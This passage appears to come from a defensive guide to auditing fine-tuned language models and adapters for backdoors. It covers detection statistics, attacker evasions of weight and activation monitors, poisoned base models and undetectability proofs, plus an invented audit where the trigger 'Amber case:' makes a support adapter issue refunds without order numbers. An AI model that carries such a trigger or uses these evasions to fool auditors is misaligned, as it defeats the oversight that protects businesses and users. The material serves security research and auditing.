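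Ordinary differences in training settings can also cause false alarms. Khilar set a detection threshold at the highest score from clean models, then tested clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Two of them scored above the threshold, by 5% and 6%. When Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to a typical size, the test flagged none of six clean models and still detected every backdoored model in that run.

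The more models a company screens, the more false alarms it has to investigate. Suppose one public fine-tune in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a test detects 90% of backdoors with a 5% false positive rate. Among 100,000 models, the test would flag 90 of the 100 backdoored ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. The company would need a second test that fails for different reasons, such as trying the candidate trigger on the model.

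### Backdoors that hide from one kind of comparison

An attacker who knows how auditors compare models can try to remove the difference they look for. Petrowitsch and colleagues made three altered versions of the model that mentions whales after a trigger string. These are the best ranks for a whale word in each version:

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Traces on ordinary text suppressed | Hidden units rearranged | Only the readers changed |
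|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activation difference, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Activation difference, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

Suppressing the traces moved the whale words from first place to 8,582nd in Diff Mining's ranking, but the best weight method still ranked a whale word first. The other two evasions hid the words from the weight methods but did not affect Diff Mining. Both models with those evasions still mentioned whales in 95 to 98% of answers to triggered prompts.

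The suppression figures may overstate how well an attacker would do. The researchers suppressed the same words they later searched for, so other words related to the behaviour might still appear in the lists. A real attacker would have to guess which words the auditor would notice.

An evasion can also leave a different clue. When the hidden units are in a new order, subtracting the base matrix mostly subtracts unrelated columns from one another. For two unrelated columns a and b of similar length:

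‖a − b‖² ≈ ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² ≈ 2‖b‖²

The relative change in the whole matrix is then around √2, or 141%. Khilar's clean fine-tunes changed the weights by about 0.1%, so an auditor who measures the size of the change before decoding it would see that something is wrong. Some format conversions also reorder weights, so the auditor should ask about conversions first. The model with only its readers changed would not stand out in this way, because many ordinary LoRA adapters also change only the readers.

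Running a weight method and an output method together would have found whale words in all of these models. But each model used only one evasion, so this doesn't show whether the two methods would work against an attacker who combined evasions.

### Attackers who know the test

Khilar also tested the weights-only trigger search against attackers who knew progressively more about how it worked:

| Attacker | Models in which the method recovered a piece of the trigger |
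|---|---|
| Makes no attempt to hide | 14 of 14 |
| Avoids some of the layers that the method reads | 12 of 14 |
| Also disguises the layers left unchanged | 10 of 12 |
| Uses a quarter or twice the usual learning rate | 4 of 4 |
| Avoids all the layers that the method reads and disguises them | 0 of 16 |
| Trains against the method's own score | 0 of 8 |

One way of hiding the backdoor from every scanned layer destroyed it in four of eight models, but another did no damage in the other eight, so an attacker would choose the second. Training against the score did no damage either. The trigger still worked every time, and accuracy on clean prompts stayed at 0.88.

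In the last group, the weights still contained evidence of the trigger. It ranked first in at least one layer of each of the eight models, but no longer ranked first when Khilar combined the layers into a single answer. Reporting the top token from each layer would have found it, but would also have given the auditor about ten candidates per model. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms this would produce.

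Scanning more layers did not solve the problem of deeply hidden backdoors, because random variation in some layers obscured the signal in others. Correcting for that variation reduced recovery of ordinary backdoors from eight of eight to three of eight.

Choosing layers by how much they had changed also failed. Low-effort attacks defeated two such rules, and a third survived by a margin of only 4%. One rule became more lenient with every clean model the auditor added, because its threshold depended on the smallest change among them. Khilar concludes that a detector should rely as little as possible on the size of the suspect model's weight changes to choose layers, since the attacker controls those sizes.

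If an attacker knows how a model will be tested, a clean result mainly shows that the model passed that particular test. Behavioural tests have the same weakness, and a signature helps only if the signer is not the attacker.

### Accuracy on larger models

Most of the successful weight tests used small models. Lelle's best statistic fell from an AUC of 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, and none of the related statistics exceeded 0.70. On the larger model, changing the random seed affected the measurements more than changing the number of poisoned rows did.

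Differences other than model size also mattered. On Llama 3.2 1B, which is smaller than the original model but from another family, the same statistic had an AUC of 0.56. Four other statistics, including the average size of the change, separated the adapters perfectly, but there were only six adapters. An auditor could not have known which statistic to use without first making labelled examples for that base model.

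Lelle's attack also needed fewer poisoned rows on the larger model, so it became cheaper as the weight test became less reliable.

Khilar, whose successful tests stop at half a billion parameters, cites two other sources that suggest weight analysis may be less reliable on larger models. The final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, found that weight analysis worked best on small models with clean reference models available, and much worse on large, complex ones. Huster and colleagues suggested that a model with spare capacity might hide a backdoor so well that weight analysis could not detect it.

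This decline varies by method. Lelle's behavioural detector and Diff Mining both worked on larger models, although the 70-billion-parameter model in the Diff Mining test had no secret trigger. Until someone tests the weight methods on larger backdoored models, an auditor should not assume that a result from a small model will hold for a larger one.

### No trusted base model

Without the base model, an auditor can't calculate the weight difference or tell which odd answers came from the fine-tuning. The auditor can sometimes use another version of the base model instead. The other option is to use methods that need only the suspect model, but these have to distinguish a backdoor from everything else unusual about the model.

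Neural Sentinel, a scanner described by Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, can work with or without a reference model. It searches for tokens that might be triggers, examines the model's internal activity and inspects its output for signs of an attacker's instructions. Tanveer tried it on 22 models:

| Actual state | Rated "backdoored" | Rated "suspicious" | Rated clean |
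|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner was correct all four times it rated a model "backdoored", but its "suspicious" rating was almost uninformative because every clean model received it too. The scanner could therefore help someone choose which models to investigate first, but it could not show that any model was clean.

The sample is too small for precise error rates. The scanner identified four of five backdoored models, so its true detection rate could be from 28 to 99%, at 95% confidence. It rated none of the 17 clean models "backdoored", but the false positive rate for that label could still be as high as 16%. Tanveer also used these models while developing the scanner, which usually makes results look better than they would on new models.

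Trigger inversion, which also doesn't require the base model, adjusts an input step by step until the suspect model produces a suspicious answer. Khilar cites a competition in which such methods recovered about 16% of the triggers hidden in Pythia language models, no better than trying random sentences.

### A base model that is already poisoned

Having the base model doesn't help if the backdoor was in it before fine-tuning began. Let P be the change that installed the backdoor in the base model, and F the change from an honest fine-tuning run:

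W_base = W_clean + P

W_suspect = W_clean + P + F

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base = F

If the base model already contains the backdoor, it cancels out of the weight difference, so the auditor sees only the legitimate changes from fine-tuning. Comparing the two models' activations or outputs is no more reliable, because both models react to the trigger in much the same way. The fine-tuning data may also be completely harmless.

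If someone tampered with a copy of a trustworthy base model, the auditor can get the original from its publisher and subtract that instead. The result is P + F, which includes the backdoor. This doesn't work if the publisher is the attacker, since no clean original exists. The auditor would then have to test the base model directly, and those tests can miss the backdoor.

*BadBone* (2026) studies poisoned image models that stay harmless until a user adapts them to a new task by prompt learning, which trains a small addition to the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. After that, an attacker can trigger the backdoor with a pattern in the image.

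According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, the backdoor's trigger succeeded 0.10% of the time in one test before adaptation by prompt learning, the same rate as in a clean model. After adaptation, it succeeded nearly 99% of the time on standard image tests. Comparing the model's weights before and after adaptation would show no change, because prompt learning doesn't alter them.

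The researchers also tried six published defences on their poisoned models. Two detectors, Neural Cleanse and ABS, classified all six models as clean. A third, MNTD, usually flagged the larger models of one type but missed most of the others. CLP, a removal method, suppressed the backdoor but left the model too damaged to use, while D-BR failed to remove it.

The attack only works if the attacker knows roughly what the user will do with the model and the user follows the attacker's scheme for matching the model's original categories to the new ones. The attacker can use images similar to the user's instead of the user's own data. With very different images, the trigger still worked in one case, but the adapted model was nearly useless at its real task, which the user would have noticed.

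BadBone is a laboratory study of image models, and it doesn't show how well the same idea would work on a language model with an ordinary LoRA adapter. Help Net Security reports no known use of the attack. Still, the study shows why a clean result for a base model may not apply to a fine-tune made from it, so the auditor should repeat the tests on the adapted model.

### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

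A better detector might catch many of the backdoors described so far, but researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, no efficient detector can exist for some others. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the model's decision on any application by making a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested.

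The first of the two proofs covers an auditor who can query the model but not inspect its weights. The backdoor works like a digital signature, so only someone with the secret key can trigger it. Without the key, an auditor cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing altered inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help the auditor make new ones. The result applies to any classifier.

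The second result covers an auditor who has the weights and the training data, but it applies only to two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, which transform the input with randomly chosen waves, and the other is a network with one hidden layer of random units. The attacker runs the correct training program on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored model from one trained honestly.

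A data review would find nothing wrong in this case. Repeating the training with the same random numbers would produce the same backdoored model, so even a complete record of the run is not enough. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several parties could generate them together. They acknowledge that this is much harder to arrange when the client also depends on the trainer's expertise.

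Both proofs assume that the auditor has limited computing power and that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on assumptions like these, although nobody has proved them. The proofs also assume that the attacker can build the mechanism into the model or control the randomness of training.

Khilar summarises several later proofs. Choudhary and colleagues proved that backdoors can also be undetectable in two common types of pretrained image model. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa found a class of deep networks in which a backdoor is undetectable even to an auditor with unlimited computing power. None of the proofs about auditors with access to the weights covers a full language model. An auditor who can't detect a backdoor can't find its trigger either, because testing the trigger would reveal the backdoor.

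Christiano and colleagues give a more general limit, for a defender who has to decide whether a particular input is a trigger. The defender's best possible confidence is about:

max(½, 1 − c · D · ε)

Here ε is the largest share of inputs on which the backdoored model may differ from the clean one, and c is a constant. D is the VC dimension, which measures how many different functions that type of model can represent. Suppose c is 1 and ε is one in a million. If D is 1,000, the limit is 99.9%, but if D is a million, it is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Language models can represent a huge variety of functions, so this formula gives their users little reassurance. The formula assumes the attacker can choose the model's function directly.

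### Why poisoned data may be a weaker weapon

An attacker who can only poison the training data has less control. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves thought backdoors installed this way would probably be detectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result about reconstructing the trigger.

A trigger can be a general rule, such as a style of writing, with no fixed phrase to block. An attacker who knows the rule can keep producing new triggers, so the defender needs to learn the rule itself. Kaneko calls the rule V, where V(x) is 1 if an input x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The argument has three steps:

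1. The attacker labels a set of examples, S, using V, and trains a model on them.
2. If the attack succeeds, the model shows the hidden behaviour on triggers and behaves normally on other inputs. Checking which of these happens gives a way to predict V(x) for a new input.
3. The training program has therefore learned V from labelled examples, so a defender with similar examples can run the same program and learn it too.

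If the backdoored model misses a share ε₁ of triggers and reacts wrongly to a share ε₀ of other inputs, the error in predicting V is at most:

ε₁ · (share of inputs that are triggers) + ε₀ · (share that are not)

For example, if ε₁ is 4%, ε₀ is 1% and there are equal numbers of each kind of input, the error is 2.5%. An attacker can't use poisoned labels to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from examples.

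Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. For the easier rule, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together as the number of examples increased. The harder rule was based on learning with rounding, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, and both the attacker and the defender stayed at chance on it. Backdoors from earlier research, with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style or word statistics, followed the same pattern.

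This doesn't contradict Khilar's 0 of 16, because Kaneko's defender starts with much more information. The defender has the weights, knows the training method, and has as many labelled examples of triggers and ordinary inputs as the attacker used. An auditor deciding whether to approve a model usually has no confirmed triggers. In one of Kaneko's experiments, labels from an existing trigger-search method could partly substitute for confirmed ones, but the defender then needed more examples, especially for complicated rules.

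The proof also covers only attacks in which the secret rule reaches the model through the labels. It does not cover an attacker who edits the weights, tampers with the random numbers, designs the training inputs around the secret, or has the model consult an outside service. Draguns and colleagues, for example, built a secret mechanism into a language model's weights. A malicious trainer can do any of these things, but a supplier who only labels some of the rows cannot. Kaneko's result is therefore more reassuring when an auditor can establish that an honest trainer trained the model on a platform the data supplier could not reach.

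The result may be most useful after an attack. If a company's model starts misbehaving and the company has kept the full prompts, its logs may contain real examples of the trigger and many ordinary requests. Investigators could use both to train a filter that recognises new triggers of the same kind.

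## Choosing the evidence for each threat: one audit worked through

The four views about which evidence to trust mostly assume different attackers. A signature protects well against someone who swaps a file after training, but not against the person who signed it. Training data can expose a dishonest supplier, but it is less reliable against a dishonest trainer, who chooses which rows to hand over. Before choosing the checks, an auditor should therefore ask who could have caused the harm and what that person controlled.

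| Threat | File comparison | Weight difference | Data review | Provenance | Behavioural tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless trainer | Finds wrong turn markers and leftover files | Shows where the model changed and whether that fits the description | Finds customer records and passwords; can miss harmless-looking rows that weaken refusals | Identifies the base, the data and the tested version, if the records are good | Measures lost abilities and weaker refusals |
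| Poisoned data supplier | Nothing, because the files look normal | May suggest a trigger or topic; a clean result rules out little | Can show the trigger and the behaviour together, if the auditor has every row | Shows who supplied each row; the honest trainer's signature covers the poison too | Confirms a suspected trigger; cannot rule out an untried one |
| Malicious trainer | Finds only crude additions, such as scripts | May catch an attacker who doesn't know the test | Little, because the trainer can supply a cleaned copy | Helps only if the record comes from a platform the trainer doesn't control | Confirms a suspected trigger, and finds harm that appears in ordinary use |
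| Altered files | Finds the change, given a trusted copy or hash | Finds edited weights, given the trainer's original | Nothing, because the data describes the original model | Shows whether the files match what the trainer signed | Shows the effect, if a prompt happens to trigger it |

If the threat is altered files, a trusted hash or signature shows whether anyone changed them, but nothing else. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, published in March 2026 by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC NZ) with agencies from several other countries, warns that these checks don't cover changes made before publication. If the threat is a supplier who poisons the data, the best evidence is the complete dataset with a record of who wrote each row. Data review and ordinary tests find most of the problems a careless trainer causes, because the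 trainer isn't hiding them.

No column is enough to rule out a malicious trainer. Lelle describes this attacker as controlling the data, the training and the model card, but unable to change the published base model or the buyer's own software. The buyer can therefore download the base model from its original publisher and repeat the fine-tuning on data the buyer has reviewed. The buyer then has to trust the base model and the data, but no longer the trainer.

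### An invented case: a support adapter from a contractor

This case and its numbers are invented. An online homeware shop has paid a contractor for a LoRA adapter that answers customers' questions. The model can look up orders and issue refunds. The contractor names the base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and supplies 9,000 of the 12,000 training conversations. It withholds the other 3,000, saying they contain another client's information. None of the files are signed. The shop's security engineer has a week and one graphics processor, and starts with the checks that need the least time and computing power.

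The file comparison takes an hour. The adapter is in safetensors format, there are no scripts, and the chat template matches the base model's. The configuration file lists a rank of 32 and the base model's name, but the field for the base model's revision is empty. The contractor may have left it blank because the adapter loads without it, or may have trained the adapter on a different copy of the base model. The next step is to find out which revision the contractor used.

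The engineer asks this along with the other provenance questions. The contractor gives a commit identifier, and the engineer downloads that version from the original publisher. The identifier doesn't prove that the contractor used that version, because an adapter doesn't contain the base weights. But the shop will load the adapter onto its own copy of the base, so a backdoor in the contractor's copy would reach the shop only if the contractor had delivered a merged model instead.

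Another answer fails its check. The contractor says that training made three passes over 12,000 conversations in batches of 16, which should take:

12,000 × 3 / 16 = 2,250 steps

The training log shows 2,325 steps, enough for 12,400 conversations. The contractor may have added a late batch and forgotten to update the manifest, or someone else may have added 400 conversations without the contractor's knowledge. The engineer asks who wrote them. The contractor replies that in the final week a subcontractor supplied 400 conversations about refunds, and neither company kept a copy.

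The engineer could reasonably stop here and ask for a new adapter, because Lelle's attack needed only 25 poisoned rows and nobody can now review these 400. But measuring the weight difference takes only minutes, so the engineer carries on.

The measurement flags the adapter because its changes are spread across the matrices more unevenly than the shop's threshold allows. The adapter may contain a backdoor, or the threshold may be wrong for it, because the shop set the threshold using rank-16 adapters and this one is rank 32. Lelle's threshold for rank 16 flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. The engineer therefore needs to know how clean rank-32 adapters score.

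To find out, the engineer trains six adapters overnight with the contractor's settings, but on public support conversations, so any poison in the contractor's rows can't affect them. The suspect adapter's score falls in the middle of their range, so the alarm isn't evidence of poisoning. But the normal score is only weak evidence that the adapter is clean, because Lelle's statistic was only slightly better than guessing on a model of similar size.

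### How likely a flagged adapter is to be malicious

Even a well-calibrated test produces mostly false alarms when malicious adapters are rare. Suppose that one adapter in 1,000 is malicious, and that a test detects 95% of malicious adapters and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Suppose a second test detects 90% and wrongly flags 5%. Among 100,000 adapters:

| Adapters remaining | Malicious | Harmless | Share that are malicious |
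|---|---|---|---|
| All adapters | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| The first test flags them | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Both tests flag them, with independent errors | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |
| Both tests flag them, with shared errors | about 86 | about 1,199 | 6.7% |

The last row assumes that the second test repeats 60% of the first test's false alarms instead of 5%.

For a single adapter, it is easier to work with odds. Each independent alarm multiplies the odds that the adapter is malicious by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate:

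(1 / 999) × (0.95 / 0.02) × (0.90 / 0.05) ≈ 0.86

Odds of 0.86 to 1 equal a probability of 0.86 / 1.86, or 46%. The formula also shows why the shop's alarm was uninformative. If a test flags every rank-32 adapter, both rates are 100%, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Security researchers have long known about this problem. Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit the usefulness of systems that detect network intrusions, and that such systems might need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and discussing false positives in light of how rare real attacks are.

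In this example, a test would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% for one alarm to make an adapter as likely malicious as not. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would require testing about 3,150 clean adapters without a false alarm.

A rate of one in 1,000 may also be too high for a public site. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran models in a monitored environment and found 41 malicious ones among 105,000 from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports 23 among 77,974, or about one in 3,400. At one in 3,400, the same two independent alarms would raise the probability to only 20%. Both studies counted models that run harmful code, so neither measures how common learned backdoors are.

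The contractor's adapter isn't a random download, though, and the 400 missing rows are a reason to be more suspicious than usual. If the engineer put the initial chance at one in 50, one alarm from the first test would raise it to 49%. That starting figure is a judgement, so the engineer should write it down and check whether a different figure would change the decision.

### Why two readings of the same weights are not independent

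Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the tests' results are independent among harmless adapters and also among malicious ones. If one test flags a harmless adapter, the other test must be no more likely to flag it than any other harmless adapter, and the same must hold for malicious adapters.

Two statistics computed from the same weight difference usually violate this condition. For example, an adapter with an unusually large singular value will often have a large Frobenius norm too, and tests of both may flag it for the same reason, such as a high learning rate or an unusual but legitimate subject.

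The tests can also miss the same models. Khilar tried to recover triggers from eight models whose early layers an attacker had left untrained. In three further versions, the attacker disguised those layers by retraining them on clean data, adding noise, or copying in changes from a clean model. The method failed on the same two models in all four versions, both with the trigger "Pelican dossier:". Khilar treats the four versions as one result with a 25% miss rate, not as four results that support one another.

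File scanners have a similar weakness. Ali and Case explain that several of them rely on lists of dangerous functions, so one unlisted substitute may get past more than one scanner. Their tool, ModelShield, records what a model does to the computer while it loads and runs. It detected all 29 published evasion techniques they tried, which no existing scanner did. ModelShield misses harmful code that never runs during the test. Because it and a scanner fail for different reasons, they work better together than two scanners do.

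An audit for learned backdoors also needs two tests, one of the weights and one of behaviour. On Lelle's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the behavioural detector missed poisoned adapters when none of its test phrases resembled the trigger, and the weight statistic caught all of those it missed. The comparison included only four clean adapters, so it is better evidence about missed backdoors than about false alarms.

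Even this pair isn't independent if the behavioural test uses only phrases found by the weight method. If the weight method misses the trigger, the behavioural test will miss it too.

Clean results have the same limits. If the two tests in the table were independent and an adapter passed both, the chance that it was malicious would fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 186,000. But the detection rates behind that figure were measured against attackers who didn't know the tests. Khilar's method failed on all eight models when the attacker trained against its score, so a clean result is hardly evidence of safety when an attacker has done this.

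### From an odd word to a working phrase

The engineer can also use the six clean adapters to apply Khilar's method for finding tokens that the suspect's weights react to unusually strongly. Most of the top words are ordinary support vocabulary, such as "refund", "case" and "parcel", but "amber" ranks third. The word may come from product descriptions, because the shop sells amber glass, or it may be part of a trigger. The engineer next needs to check whether the supplied conversations can account for it.

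Only three of the 9,000 conversations contain "amber", and all three are about a lamp. Three seem too few to put the word near the top of the ranking, although the ranking doesn't measure word frequency. The word may come from conversations the engineer hasn't seen, or it may be noise in a method that Khilar tested only on models of up to half a billion parameters. The engineer has to run the adapter to tell which.

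The engineer replaces the refund tool with a fake one that records each call, and writes 50 refund requests that give no order number. The adapter is supposed to ask for one. The engineer tries "amber" alone and then with other words from the top of the list, and repeats the best combination on 50 new requests:

| Text before the request | Refunds issued without an order number |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 50 |
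| "Green case:" | 1 of 50 |
| "Amber parcel:" | 2 of 50 |
| "Amber case:" | 41 of 50 |

The six clean adapters issue no more than two such refunds with any of these phrases.

The phrase clearly changes what the adapter does, so the base rate now matters only for judging why. The subcontractor may have reused conversations from a company whose staff mark urgent cases amber and refund them without further checks, or somebody may have planted the phrase to steal money. The 400 missing conversations might have shown which explanation is right.

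The engineer was also lucky. The missing conversations made up about 3% of the training data, a much smaller share than the poisoned examples in Khilar's experiments or those of Petrowitsch and colleagues. "Amber" could easily have ranked too low for anyone to notice. Even then, the 400 unexplained rows would have been a good enough reason not to approve the adapter.

### The decision

The shop has four options. It could approve the adapter if the engineer had checked for each likely threat and verified an explanation for every finding. It could restrict the adapter, for example by removing the refund tool and having staff read each answer before sending it. It could retrain from a known base if it had usable data. Otherwise, it could reject the adapter and look for another supplier.

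The engineer can't recommend approval, because anyone who learned the phrase could get a refund, whatever the subcontractor intended. Restricting the adapter would prevent the theft, but staff would then have to read every answer, which the shop bought the adapter to avoid. The engineer therefore recommends retraining on the contractor's other 9,000 conversations, which would take less than a night.

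The conversations still come from the contractor, so the engineer searches them for triggers, links and commands before using them. NCSC NZ advises keeping outside data on an isolated system until it has passed such tests.

The new adapter goes through the same behavioural tests. With "Amber case:", it issues a refund without an order number on 1 of 50 requests, the same rate as without the phrase. If the phrase had still raised the rate, the cause would have been in the 9,000 conversations or the base model. The new adapter handles complicated refunds less well than the old one, probably because it was trained on fewer examples.

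The shop also changes its refund software to reject any request without a valid order number. This takes little work and would have blocked the refunds triggered by the amber phrase even if the audit had missed it. An adapter could still refund a real order that doesn't qualify, so the shop also sets a daily limit on refunds.

### The audit record

The record for the delivered adapter fits on one page:

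| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Do not deploy. Retrain from the named base on the 9,000 supplied conversations after searching them. |
| Files covered | Hashes of the adapter, configuration, tokenizer and chat template; commit and hashes of the base model |
| Main finding | "Amber case:" led to refunds without an order number on 41 of 50 requests, compared with 1 of 50 without it. |
| Failed provenance answer | The contractor reported 12,000 conversations. The log shows enough steps for 12,400. |
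| Harmless alarm | The weight statistic exceeded a threshold meant for rank 16. It was normal compared with six clean adapters of rank 32. |
| Unknown | Who wrote the amber conversations, and why |
| Not checked | The 3,400 conversations we did not receive; backdoors in the base model; triggers outside our candidate list; languages other than English; conversations longer than ten turns |
| Repeat the audit if | Any hash changes, or the model gets a new tool |

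The "not checked" row is the most important one for a busy manager to read. Without it, someone could easily shorten "no other backdoor found" to "no other backdoors" before the record reaches the person who approves the next version. The retrained adapter needs its own record, because it has different hashes and the engineer has seen all its fine-tuning data.

### When to call a specialist

The engineer didn't need a specialist because the shop could replace the adapter without finding out exactly how it worked. If the contractor had supplied no data and the shop still wanted to keep the adapter, it would have needed a specialist to find out which other phrases worked and whether they could be removed. An engineer should also call a specialist if a weight alarm persists after a comparison with matched clean adapters and no candidate phrase explains it.

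If a model could do serious damage because it can move large sums, change production systems or advise patients, a specialist should review it before approval even if every check is clean, because these checks are weakest against a capable attacker. If the evidence points to deliberate fraud, the engineer should keep the original files, logs and messages unchanged and bring in the company's incident-response team and lawyers before telling the contractor what the audit found.
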